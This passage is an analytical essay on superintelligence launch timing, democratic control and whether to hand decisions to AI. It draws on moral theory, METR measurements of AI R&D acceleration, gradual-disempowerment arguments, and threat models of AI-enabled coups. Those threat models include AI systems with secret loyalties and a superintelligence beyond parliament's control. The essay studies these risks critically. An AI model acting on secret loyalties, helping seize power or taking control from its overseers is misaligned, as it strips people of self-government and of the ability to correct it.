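The philosopher R. M. Hare defended utilitarianism against similar examples by saying that real people don't enjoy cruelty enough for their pleasure to outweigh the suffering it causes. Chang answers that the pleasure needn't be more intense if enough people share it. So a small minority could still lose out to a very large, prejudiced majority. Most people will find this harder to accept than a theory that breaks the Pareto principle in a rare case, so Kaplow and Shavell's theorem is not a strong enough reason to give up rights.

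### The same launch, with a vote

The dispute over when to launch superintelligence differs from both examples because launching it is not a private matter and people disagree about it. Neither theorem therefore settles what to do. In the example based on Bostrom's model, the risk that everyone dies at launch is 10% now, 5% in two years and 2% in ten. People alive today can expect 1,260 more years of life if the launch happens now, 1,267 if in two years and 1,077 if in ten. Suppose a majority has voted to wait ten years.

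A utilitarian who counts only living people would prefer the two-year wait and treat the vote mainly as evidence of what people want. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, majority rule maximises total welfare when everyone has the same amount at stake. If stakes differ, each vote would need a weight proportional to what the voter stands to gain or lose.

In this case, waiting ten years instead of two would give the 78% of people who survive the wait about 50 extra expected years each. But about 17% would die between the two dates, and each of them would lose more than 1,300 expected years. If people knew which group they were in and voted selfishly, the ten-year wait would win easily, yet average life expectancy would fall by 190 years. A utilitarian who overrode the vote on these grounds would have to be confident of the figures and also count the damage to democracy.

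### Growth within rights

In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), the economist Tyler Cowen proposes a theory that gives weight to both welfare and rights. He summarizes it in Cato Unbound (2019) as a commitment to sustainable economic growth and absolute human rights. He counts leisure and the environment as part of wealth.

Cowen begins his argument for growth with the problem of comparing one person's gain with another's loss. He thinks we can mostly avoid it by looking far enough ahead, because almost everyone is better off in a much richer society. Small differences in growth matter greatly over time. If the United States had grown one percentage point less per year from 1870 to 1990, he writes, it would have ended up with Mexico's standard of living. He also thinks that people's welfare doesn't matter less just because they live in the future.

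These views explain why Cowen makes rights absolute. If people could trade rights for growth, the benefits of growth would eventually outweigh any right. In a passage that his colleague Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib, Cowen describes rights as side constraints in Nozick's sense, but he means a short list of prohibitions on murder, torture and abuse, without Nozick's strict views on property and tax. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) similarly suggests excluding uses of AI systems that violate minimum rights and then comparing the rest on their merits.

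Applying Cowen's theory to the launch requires a view about risk. If any chance of killing innocent people violates their rights, the theory forbids all three options, including the one with a 2% risk. If some risk is acceptable, the choice depends on growth. An extinct society has no growth, and Cowen gives future people full weight, so he has a strong reason to accept a longer delay for a safer launch.

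The case for waiting ten years rather than two is stronger the longer civilisation would otherwise last. Suppose every year after a successful launch is equally good and the years before it count for nothing. The ten-year wait is then better if civilisation would otherwise last more than about 260 years. Cowen guessed in *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments* (2018), an episode of the podcast Conversations with Tyler, that it would last for centuries but not for 50,000 years. By that estimate, waiting ten years is probably better. If growth kept improving life without limit, delay would leave every later generation worse off, and the answer might change. But Cowen expects technology to make life perhaps twice as good, not a thousand times better.

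The vote might not matter at all on this theory. Cowen calls rights a placeholder in his argument and doesn't set out their scope, and overruling a referendum is neither murder nor torture. Someone who added the right to self-government to the list would have to accept the ten-year wait whatever its effect on growth, so the choice of rights can decide the case. Caplan makes a related complaint, arguing that Cowen's absolute ban on killing innocent people should make him a pacifist, since modern wars always involve such killing.

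Cowen also allows people to violate rights to prevent something like the end of the world. That exception would rarely matter in ordinary politics, but preventing extinction is one of the main reasons to delay AI. A government could use the exception to justify spying on every AI researcher, or launching its own system early for fear of a more reckless rival. The theory would need a rule about how likely the catastrophe must be and who decides whether it is likely enough.

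### Ranking values and weighing them

In a strict ranking, one value comes first and the next matters only to break a tie. Rawls gave basic liberties this kind of priority over income. If self-government comes first and people vote to wait ten years before advancing AI, society should wait, even if the delay shortened each person's expected life by a thousand years.

If the highest value is instead to avoid killing people, a strict ranking again favours waiting ten years, because the risk is lowest. But it would also favour waiting another century to reduce the risk from 2% to 1.9%. Lower values would hardly ever count, because two options almost never carry exactly the same risk. Supporters of a strict ranking can avoid this by deciding that some level of risk is low enough. If they accept anything up to 5%, the two-year and ten-year waits both qualify, and they would choose two years on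 grounds of welfare. They would still have to explain why the limit is 5% and not 3%, since a 3% limit would lead them to choose ten years.

Weighing values against one another avoids these sudden jumps. Following the vote means waiting ten years instead of two, which reduces life expectancy by 190 years, or about 15%. Someone who would give up 20% of their expected life for self-government should accept the ten-year wait, and someone who would give up only 5% should not. Kaplow and Shavell's objection doesn't apply here, because most people voted for the longer wait and so following the vote can't go against everyone's wishes.

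The right weight is hard to find. Berlin thought that values have no common measure, and if he was right, no exact percentage is correct. People can still make some comparisons. Most would presumably follow the vote if it reduced life expectancy by a week, and many would hesitate if it meant losing a thousand years. But 15% may fall in the range where reasonable people disagree. A second vote to set the weight wouldn't settle the disagreement, because anyone who doubted the first vote's authority would also doubt the second's.

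### Uncertainty between theories

People who can't decide which ethical theory is right can divide influence among several, as in Bostrom's "moral parliament". Suppose an official gives 25% of the seats to the view that the strongest individual complaint should win, which favours launching now for the sake of dying patients. The view that counts the total welfare of living people gets 40% and favours the two-year wait. Respect for the vote and the impersonal view share the remaining 35%, and both favour waiting ten years.

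In votes between two options at a time, the two-year wait beats launching now by 75% to 25% and the ten-year wait by 65% to 35%. The result would change only if the official gave more than half the seats to the views that favour ten years.

Voting doesn't always produce a clear winner. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that when there are at least three options, no way of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions in every case. Philosophers have applied his theorem to rankings by different ethical theories. The launch case avoids the problem because the options differ mainly in how long people wait. If each theory ranks options lower the further they are from its top option, no cycle can arise, and the winner is the top option of the theory in the middle.

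This method ignores how much is at stake under each theory. An official could multiply the probability of each theory by the size of the gain or loss under it, but this would require a common scale. On many such scales, the impersonal view would dominate even with a probability of 1%, because it counts an enormous number of possible people.

Bargaining lets the imaginary delegates take account of stakes without such a scale. The delegates for welfare might get a launch in two years by promising the delegates for self-government that it will go ahead only if citizens approve it in a second vote. This compromise may be better than any of the three original options, because it gives people a chance to change their minds. But the seats still depend on one official's opinions, and citizens who voted for a ten-year wait could reasonably complain if an official treated their decision as just one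 consideration among several.

### Criteria that many people could accept

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) try to give advice without choosing or weighing ethical theories. They ask how the arrival of superintelligence should change people's priorities, whatever those priorities were. They call this a "vector field" approach because it gives a direction of change from many starting points. For example, socialists and libertarians disagree about how much a state should do for the poor, but both might support doing more if it became extremely cheap.

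By one calculation, if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of it would provide everyone with $40,000 a year. Even people who care only a little about poverty could then agree to end it. The same reasoning applies to other goals that few people oppose for reasons other than cost.

They also argue that sharing the benefits is fair. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would be exposed to the risk of a launch, so she should receive a share of the gains if it goes well. Sharing power appeals more to self-interest, because nobody knows who will control superintelligence, and most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives.

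Bostrom and colleagues' other criteria include fast progress, good safety techniques, and political stability. They also want governments to be able to make decisions quickly or, failing that, to slow AI down until decision-making catches up. Meeting these criteria would improve any of the three launch plans, but they don't determine which plan is best. Fast progress favours an early launch and safety a later one, and the balance is left to each person's values. A launch in two years with the benefits shared would meet more of the criteria than a launch in ten years that enriched a single company.

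They also don't say whether to follow the vote. They list consent and political participation as widely accepted principles, but think people may have to reconsider both. For example, consent would mean much less if an AI system could persuade almost anyone of almost anything. If such a system had campaigned for the ten-year wait, even someone committed to democracy might doubt the result.

Some of Bostrom and colleagues' criteria are also more controversial than the method suggests. If catastrophe is otherwise likely, they want someone to be able to impose drastic measures, which might include intensive global surveillance. Many liberals would reject that. They aim to be fairly neutral between views common among "influential actors", but everyone else may still reject a policy that powerful people accept.

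### When the numbers are close

The theories lead to such different conclusions about the launch partly because living people lose so much if the vote is followed. The example assumes that about 2.5% of people die each year before the launch, and that a successful launch lets people live another 1,400 years on average. The size of the loss depends on both assumptions, and the table shows what happens when either one changes. The 0.75% death rate is closer to the actual worldwide rate. The last column keeps the original death rate but assumes that superintelligence doesn't cure ageing and that people live only 60 more years with it, compared with 40 without it.

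| Launch | Expected years, original example | Expected years, 0.75% death rate | Expected years, ageing not cured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1,260 | 1,260 | 54.0 |
| In 2 years | 1,267 | 1,312 | 56.2 |
| In 10 years | 1,077 | 1,282 | 54.6 |
| Loss from following the vote | 190 (15%) | 30 (2%) | 1.5 (3%) |

With either change, someone willing to give up 5% of their expected life for self-government would follow the vote instead of overriding it. Leaving aside effects on democracy, a utilitarian who counts only living people would still slightly prefer the two-year wait. But overriding a vote can make people less willing to accept later results, and that harm could easily outweigh a loss of 2% or 3%. Delegates for welfare in a moral parliament would also have less reason to oppose the ten-year wait. People who follow the impersonal view or put self-government first would favour waiting ten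 years in all three versions.

Even when people still disagree, choosing the wrong theory does less harm. An official who wrongly followed the vote in the last version would reduce life expectancy by a year and a half rather than 190 years. It may therefore be more useful to find out how quickly safety research reduces the risk, or whether superintelligence would cure ageing, than to settle which ethical theory is correct.

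Even when the numbers are close, someone who thinks any risk of killing innocent people violates their rights would reject all three launches. The agreement also depends on how people voted. If the majority had voted to launch now, anyone who put self-government first would have to accept a 10% risk of extinction, while someone who took the impersonal view would still want to wait ten years. Living people might lose only a couple of expected years by following that vote, but the impersonal view also counts all the later generations who would never exist if humanity went extinct.

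## Does advancing AI weaken human control and self-government in practice?

The examples about launching superintelligence assumed that citizens could vote on the launch and that whoever controlled the AI would obey the result. AI progress may undermine both assumptions. It could move faster than the institutions people use to make decisions, make governments less dependent on the people they govern, or give a few people enough power to ignore everyone else. Some of the evidence comes from measurements, but much of it comes from forecasts about systems that nobody has built.

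### Laws take years and models take months

Amodei observes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that AI models could barely program four years ago and now write most of the software at the leading AI companies. Congress, by contrast, can take several years to pass a single law. Amodei, whose company Anthropic helps set the pace of AI development, thinks governments that have begun to act are still at least a year behind.

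METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure whether AI progress is speeding up. A small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The team estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, the earlier period given in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI helping with the research.

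Suppose a law takes three years to draft, pass and bring into force. If AI improves twice as fast as it used to, the law will apply to systems that are ahead of those that prompted it by what used to be six years of progress. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the test scores, so the gap could be anywhere from 3.3 to 8.7 years. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times, or 4.2 years. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026) described Anthropic as developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. But METR mostly measured tasks with clear answers, and messier work may not have sped up as much.

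Citizens can't check the estimate themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative because, the company said, it could help other developers go faster. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had hardly accelerated, apart from one jump. The acceleration becomes clear only when the company's unreleased models are included. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A legislature that learns of such things months later is slow to respond partly because it lacks information that it could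 demand by law.

The gap in speed could grow much wider. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They estimate that the computing power available to run AI grows about 2.5-fold each year, while the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold. Together these trends multiply the work AI can do by about 25 each year, whereas human research effort grows by less than 5%. If AI came to do as much research as people and the trends continued, it would do about 25 times as much a year later.

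MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate what this could mean for governments by imagining the past century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a 24-hour deadline would have led them to a much riskier decision. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't claim that faster progress would be worse overall. They expect it to be uneven, with mathematics and software speeding up more than fields that need slow experiments, such as drug development.

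Laws can be general, so legislatures don't have to respond to every new model. A ban on fraud, for example, also covers fraud committed with next year's AI. Legislatures can also act early, as California, New York and Illinois did when they passed laws requiring AI developers to be more open about safety. But early rules may focus on the wrong things. Amodei writes that in voluntary frameworks like Anthropic's, requirements that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are left out. Such mistakes are much harder to correct in a law than in a company's own rules.

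Slow adoption also gives institutions time, since a new model changes little in a hospital or court until people there use it, which may take years. This is a good reply where the harm depends on wide use, as with job losses, but a weak one where the danger lies inside the companies. In Gultasli's interview *Tom Davidson* for the European Center for Populism Studies, Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, suggests that a company might keep its best systems to itself and use them to build better ones. Some communities in the United States have objected to new data centres, but a better algorithm gives them nothing visible to object to. Davidson's personal estimate is that there is about a 50% chance of a runaway process of this kind within five years.

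Davidson wants governments to use AI to speed up their own work. Britain and Germany, for example, could each explain their needs to an AI system, and the two systems could work out an arms agreement within a day for human leaders to approve. This might help in a crisis. But leaders and voters would still need time to understand the agreements, and ministers who signed them without reading them would not really be making the decisions.

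### Governments that need their people less

People could also lose control of society slowly, without any AI system disobeying its instructions. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments serve people partly because they depend on them to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers and officials. They think this dependence may matter even more than voters' power to remove a bad government. A government that needs skilled workers, for instance, has a reason to build schools. They give South Korea and Taiwan as examples of autocracies where investment in education helped bring about democracy two generations later.

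AI could weaken this dependence even if nobody intended it to. Companies that replace workers with cheaper AI will tend to outcompete those that don't. Wages, which have made up about 60% of the American economy for over a century, would then shrink as a share of income, and governments would have to collect more of their taxes from AI profits.

Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from working people and 20% from six equally large AI companies. If a quarter of the workers go on strike, the government loses 20% of its revenue while the strike lasts. If the shares are reversed, the same strike costs it only 5%, but a single AI company could cost it 13% by moving abroad. The government then has more reason to please that company than to please the strikers.

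Oil-rich states are the closest existing comparison. A government funded by oil can avoid taxing its people and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, so it has less need to give anyone else a say. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI revenue to have a similar effect. In the milder of the two outcomes they describe, relative disempowerment, people remain well off but have little influence over the economy or the state. In the other, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford even necessities because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy.

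Taxing AI and giving everyone an income would prevent poverty, but it wouldn't restore people's influence, because they would depend on the government without it needing them in return. Kulveit and colleagues add that the losses of influence reinforce one another, since companies that grow rich from AI can spend some of that money to influence politicians and public opinion.

Nobody has observed this whole process. The study of facial recognition in China shows one part of it, because AI appeared to make protest less effective there. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for early signs among individuals in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions. The study distinguishes disempowerment from deference, which can be harmless, as when someone follows good advice about a tax form.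 Its results are weak evidence about whether governments will need people less.

The argument's main weakness is that it leaves little room for resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse. People who expect a threat may organise against it before it arrives, just as customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money. Jedlička therefore thinks the greatest disruption might come from people's reactions to the prospect of advanced AI. If he is right, much of the conflict would occur while employers and governments still needed workers, so a strike could still succeed. But workers in one country may hesitate to stay on strike if they expect foreign competitors to automate anyway.

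The comparison with oil has exceptions too. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Rich democracies also pay pensions to millions of retired people whose labour they don't need. But retired people vote alongside their working children, and no country has tested whether democracy survives when the economy needs almost nobody's labour. AI that replaced most workers would probably remove one of democracy's supports, but strong institutions might survive the loss.

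### Power without cooperation

Davidson also worries about people who would deliberately use AI to seize power. Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and they can refuse. If a president ordered illegal mass surveillance, some officials would question or delay the order, but AI systems built for complete obedience would not.

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* describes three ways AI could make a coup easier. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal only to them. Someone could give AI systems secret, hard-to-detect loyalties. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that surpasses human experts at planning, weapons design and cyberattacks. Forethought thinks the most likely plotters are heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that they could succeed even in an established democracy.

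A broader argument is that superintelligence would end liberal democracy by default, even if it did exactly what its owner wanted. Parliaments and courts can restrain powerful people because police and soldiers enforce their decisions. Suppose the director of a government laboratory controls a superintelligence that could defeat the army. If parliament orders the director to hand it over, the director can refuse, and nobody can enforce the order. Elections might continue, but only as long as the director allowed them, much as the slave in Pettit's example can do as he likes only while his master remains kind.

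This argument assumes that one group gets so far ahead that nobody else can resist. A balance of power might survive if many people controlled advanced AI and no new system could overpower all the copies of the previous one. But frontier models are expensive to train, and companies have commercial reasons to keep control of them. They may also limit access for safety reasons. Davidson notes that Anthropic reportedly held back its Claude Mythos model from wide release because it was exceptionally good at hacking. He fears that such restrictions could leave a few hundred or a few thousand people in control of an enormously powerful technology.

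One remedy is to build AI that can refuse some instructions, which Davidson thinks is necessary for systems that replace officials. Amodei wants courts and legislatures to oversee autonomous weapons, perhaps with judges able to switch them off, and would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons.

This remedy brings the two kinds of human control into conflict. An AI system that refuses illegal orders can protect society from its operator, but people then rely on the system's judgement about what is illegal. If that judgement is bad, they may find the system harder to correct. Courts with the power to overrule both the operator and the system could reduce this problem if they remained independent.

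Nobody has yet staged a coup with AI, and forecasts of one depend on systems more capable than those now in use. Carvalho (2025), an economist at Oxford, treats the collapse of democratic institutions through extreme economic concentration as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome. He also thinks AI could bring abundance and unprecedented freedom. But frontier AI is already concentrated, because only a handful of companies can afford to build the strongest models.

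### States that become too strong or too weak

A government can also be too weak to protect people's freedom. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) applies a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that liberty survives in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society are both strong enough to keep each other in check. A state that overpowers society becomes despotic, while one that can't keep order leaves people without reliable protection from one another.

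*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) scores countries on the strength of their state and their society. By these scores, China left the corridor for despotism after 1949, Somalia's society is much stronger than its barely present state, and Britain, India and the United States end up inside the corridor. The scores illustrate the theory more than they test it, because a language model may have learned the classification from Acemoglu and Robinson's book.

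AI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction. Bullock and colleagues fear that surveillance and automated administration could make the state too strong, or that private groups with powerful AI could make it unable to govern. In a summary for ARI, an American AI policy group, Bullock argues that new technologies can destabilize liberal democracy. Computers, he notes, have enabled digital surveillance but have also given people new tools for undermining governments.

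Wider access to powerful AI makes it harder for one group to seize control, but it also gives more people the means to attack a power grid or design a virus. A society might reduce both risks by spreading access to most kinds of AI while restricting a few dangerous abilities, though someone would then have to decide which abilities to restrict.

Countries that leave the corridor can return to it. Chile left it with the 1973 coup and moved back towards it after 1990. General Pinochet lost a referendum in 1988 and could not count on the rest of the military to help him ignore the result. A ruler with obedient AI soldiers might not need such help, so AI could make despotism harder to reverse as well as easier to establish.

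### AI that helps citizens take part

AI can also strengthen self-government, and researchers have tested this in experiments. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested the Habermas Machine in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They asked people in Britain, usually in groups of about five, to discuss questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

Each person first wrote an opinion. A language model drafted several statements that the group might accept, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The program then combined the predicted rankings to choose a statement, rather than just following the most enthusiastic member. Members criticised the chosen statement, the program revised it, and the members voted on the results.

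The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the program's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average, and the revised statements gave weight to minority criticisms. Tessler and colleagues found similar results in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public.

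A preference of 56% to 44% is a modest advantage, but a program like the Habermas Machine can serve thousands of groups at once, which human mediators can't do cheaply. But it doesn't check facts, so a group could agree on something false. The experiments measured whether people agreed, which doesn't by itself show that they made a better decision.

Later work shows how the same technology can mislead people. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. They found that the methods which made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Participants may not be able to tell whether they are using a mediator designed to find common ground or a chatbot designed to win votes, so it matters who runs the program and whether independent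 researchers can inspect it.

AI can also help people who find official language hard to understand. In *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Sharoff argues that public debate favours those who already know its vocabulary and style. A language model could explain a planning proposal in plain words and help a resident turn a complaint about noise into an argument that the council has to answer. But Sharoff warns that the model may introduce bias or false information. In another chapter, Pournaras reports that fairer voting methods, which the Swiss city of Aarau has used, can reduce the bias that AI voting assistants introduce. Institutions can therefore prevent some of the harm without waiting for better models.

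Amodei suggests giving anyone who faces legal or regulatory action access to AI at least as capable as the government's. Someone wrongly accused of welfare fraud could then use it to check the agency's calculations and prepare an appeal. This would reduce an inequality that long predates AI, since agencies have usually had more expert help than claimants. It would do less for people the agency watched in secret, because they wouldn't know they had anything to appeal.

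The measured benefits of AI for democracy are small so far, and the most serious dangers are still forecasts. These facts don't show whether the benefits or the dangers will matter more. Better deliberation can slightly improve many decisions, but a successful seizure of power could end self-government.

### What slower progress or wider control would change

Some of these dangers come from the speed of AI progress or from who controls the technology, and others would remain even if AI advanced slowly under many owners. The table shows how each danger would change if the same abilities arrived over decades or if many people controlled them.

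| Danger | Same AI, arriving slowly | Same AI, controlled by many |
|---|---|---|
| Laws fall behind | Much smaller | Possibly larger, with more developers to oversee |
| Governments need citizens less | Still present, but with more time to respond | Smaller if citizens own much of the AI |
| A few people seize power | Smaller, because leads matter less | Much smaller |
| Private groups overwhelm the state | Smaller, with more time to build defences | Larger |
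| Persuasive AI misleads voters | Somewhat smaller, as people learn to recognise it | Mixed, with more competing messages |

The pace of AI progress affects how easily one company could seize power. If AI advanced ten times as fast as before, a company six months ahead of its rivals would have a lead worth five years at the old pace. That might be enough to overpower them, while a six-month lead at the old pace probably would not be. Slower progress would therefore make a seizure of power less likely, even if the same companies kept control. But if everyone slowed down except one secret project, a seizure of power would become more likely.

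Wider ownership of AI companies could preserve some of the government's dependence on citizens that Kulveit and colleagues fear losing. If citizens owned most AI companies through pension funds, for example, a government would still get its revenue from assets that belonged to the public. But citizens would need to be able to use their ownership. If fund managers ignored them, they would have an income but little influence, and a government that no longer needed their labour might find it easier to seize the fund.

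The danger most closely tied to AI progress itself is thus that governments will depend less on people. This danger comes from AI replacing people, which not every advance does. For example, a model that finds a drug no chemist could have found advances AI but leaves governments as dependent on taxpayers as before. That dependence would fall if a model did the work of every chemist, clerk and soldier, even if it took fifty years to build one.

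## Is human control of AI worth keeping for its own sake?

AI could take control from people against their wishes, but people might also hand it over willingly because they expect AI to decide better than they do. AI companies argued publicly about this in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for the news site Axios that a common view inside Anthropic favours surrendering some decisions to superintelligent AI. On this view, refusing to give AI control becomes irrational or even unethical once it can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person. In response, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future, and Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, rejected any "handover" of society to AI.

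Amodei replied the same day, calling it absurd to suggest he wanted people to "surrender human free will". Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he argued AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". In *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, Constantin (2026) writes that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but thought differently about particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying that giving AI more freedom in such tasks is often desirable and will save many lives. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without building their products any differently.

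Observers disagree about whether to believe Dario Amodei's disavowal of AI handoverism. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds it consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Amodei's own writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. The argument for handing control to AI needs an answer regardless of who holds it.

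### The argument for handing over

*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who says that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity than keep giving it instructions.

The argument for handing decisions to AI has two premises: that control over a decision matters only because of how the decision turns out, and that AI will eventually make reliably better decisions than people do. If both are true, people should hand over each kind of decision, including how to govern a country, as soon as AI becomes better at it.

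Suppose a health ministry's officials pick the better treatment programme in 70 cases out of 100, an AI system picks it in 90, and each mistake causes 50 deaths. Keeping the officials in charge would then lead to 1,000 more deaths for every hundred decisions. Anyone who wants to keep them in charge has to explain what justifies those deaths. This is hard for someone who values democracy only as a means to welfare, as Mill mostly did.

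The ministry could take the decisions back if the AI's results got worse, but a godlike AI could presumably stop anyone from doing that. A permanent handover would therefore also give up the value of being able to change course.

### Judging a better judge

People must be able to judge an AI system's record for themselves, as Rost noted, and this is harder when the system makes better decisions than they do. Driving is an easy case because anyone can count crashes. Even there, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more people per mile than American drivers. Governments make far fewer decisions than drivers do, the results can take decades to appear, and nobody sees what the rejected policy would have done.

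Comparing an AI system with experts doesn't solve the problem. If the experts are right in 90 cases out of 100, an AI that is right in all 100 will agree with them in 90. An AI that copies the experts' answers except in ten cases where they were right will also agree with them in 90, but it will be right in only 80. Until the results come in, the experts can't tell from how often each system agrees with them which one is better than they are and which is worse.

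American courts have faced a milder form of this difficulty since 1887, when Congress created an expert commission to regulate the railways. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, calls it the "capability-accountability trap". Governments need experts to handle complicated technology, but the more expert an agency becomes, the less judges, legislators and voters can follow what it does. Justice John Paul Stevens admitted during a technical air pollution case, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Courts responded largely by checking procedure, asking whether an agency had kept a record and given reasons, and seldom whether it had reached the right answer.

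Judges who defer to an AI system in this way could be relying on reasons that played no part in its decision. Caputo warns that language models can produce plausible explanations that don't reflect what drove their output, and that officials meant to check a program's recommendations tend to approve them. Agencies could monitor how often each official overrules the program. An official who never does, or who approves cases faster than anyone could read them, is probably not checking.

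Caputo nevertheless thinks AI could make government easier to oversee. It could translate technical records into plain language and point out the assumptions behind a conclusion. Checking an answer also generally takes less work than producing one. Researchers may learn to inspect a model's internal reasoning, which nobody can do with a human claims examiner. But Caputo accepts that the plan works only if the work of oversight grows more slowly than the complexity of the decisions.

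That condition is also a useful test for handing over decisions. A mathematician can rely on a proof too long for anyone to read if a simple program can check every line. No such program can check whether a country should let its cities grow or spend more on the old than on the young. People could ask a second AI system to check the first, but they would then need a reason to trust the second. Still, the problem is a lack of evidence, so better methods of checking might solve it. The problem justifies keeping control until people can test the system, and keeping the power to take decisions back, but it doesn't show that people should stay in control forever.

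### Skill and the right to decide

Some decisions also require a choice between values. Consider a program that allocates a kidney to one of two patients. Asha would gain 20 years of life and has waited one year, while Tom would gain 8 years and has waited seven. Let *w* be the number of years of life gained that count for as much as one year of waiting. Tom should receive the kidney if

8 + 7*w* > 20 + *w*

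which is true when *w* is greater than 2. Perfect medical prediction would supply the 8 and the 20, but it would not supply *w*. Whoever sets *w* decides which patient gets the kidney.

A defender of handing over control might reply that there is a correct value of *w* and that a very capable AI would know it. Even if this is true, David Estlund's argument in *Democratic Authority* (2008) still applies. Estlund, who named the expert/boss fallacy, grants that political questions can have correct answers and that some people know them better than others, but he denies that this knowledge entitles them to rule.

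Estlund holds that power over people needs a justification that is acceptable from every reasonable point of view. People can reasonably disagree about who the political experts are. Graduates, for example, might share a bias that nobody has detected, and if they had extra votes, the harm from that bias could outweigh the benefit of their education. A patient can reasonably question an AI's judgement too, because the company that trains the model and the people who rate its answers influence what it treats as a fair value of *w*.

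Democracy avoids this problem because nobody has to accept that somebody else is wiser. Estlund compares it to a jury, whose verdict binds people even if a well-informed spectator knows it is mistaken. But he doesn't think fairness is enough, since tossing a coin would also be fair. He thinks democratic procedures must also tend to produce better decisions than chance. His argument would therefore weaken if voters became very bad at deciding.

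It also has an exception that supporters of AI could use. Estlund describes a flight attendant who, after a plane crash, tells a passenger to help the injured. The passenger is obliged to obey, even without having agreed to, because refusing would be wrong. It might also be wrong to refuse directions from an AI system that could clearly coordinate the response to a deadly epidemic better than any ministry. The system's authority would be limited to the emergency, just as the flight attendant's authority over the passengers ends once the injured are safe.

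Citizens could also vote to give an AI system authority, much as parliaments give central banks authority over interest rates. This seems legitimate as long as they can withdraw it. A permanent transfer would bind later citizens who had no vote, and even Mill, a defender of liberty, thought people could not validly sell themselves into slavery. Lovely (2026) raises a similar problem about earlier choices in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objecting that nobody voted to build machines meant to replace human labour, so the public gets a say only after companies have made the most important decision.

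Officials may leave choices between values to a program without noticing, or to avoid blame. Caputo calls this "value laundering" because a contested political judgement, once built into a program, looks like a technical result. He would require agencies to put on record how they set the parameters that involve such judgements, including the error rates they tolerate. A hospital could then use the program to predict how long each patient would live, while an accountable body set *w* in public.

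### What a well-run life might lack

Even if people could verify that an AI system governed well and had properly authorised it, they might still lose something by no longer directing their own society. Manuel Quezon, who became president of the Philippines in 1935 while it was under American rule, said he would prefer a government run like hell by Filipinos to one run like heaven by Americans. He exaggerated for effect, but many people who wanted independence would have wanted it even from a competent empire. Similarly, if an adult's parents chose their job, home and spouse, most people would think the adult's life lacked something, even if it was pleasant.

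Teslo has this kind of loss in mind when describing a future in which people are "comfortably maintained" but no longer decide their civilisation's direction. Amodei seems to recognise it too. According to Mills, he has said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions, which implies that he doesn't value control only for its results.

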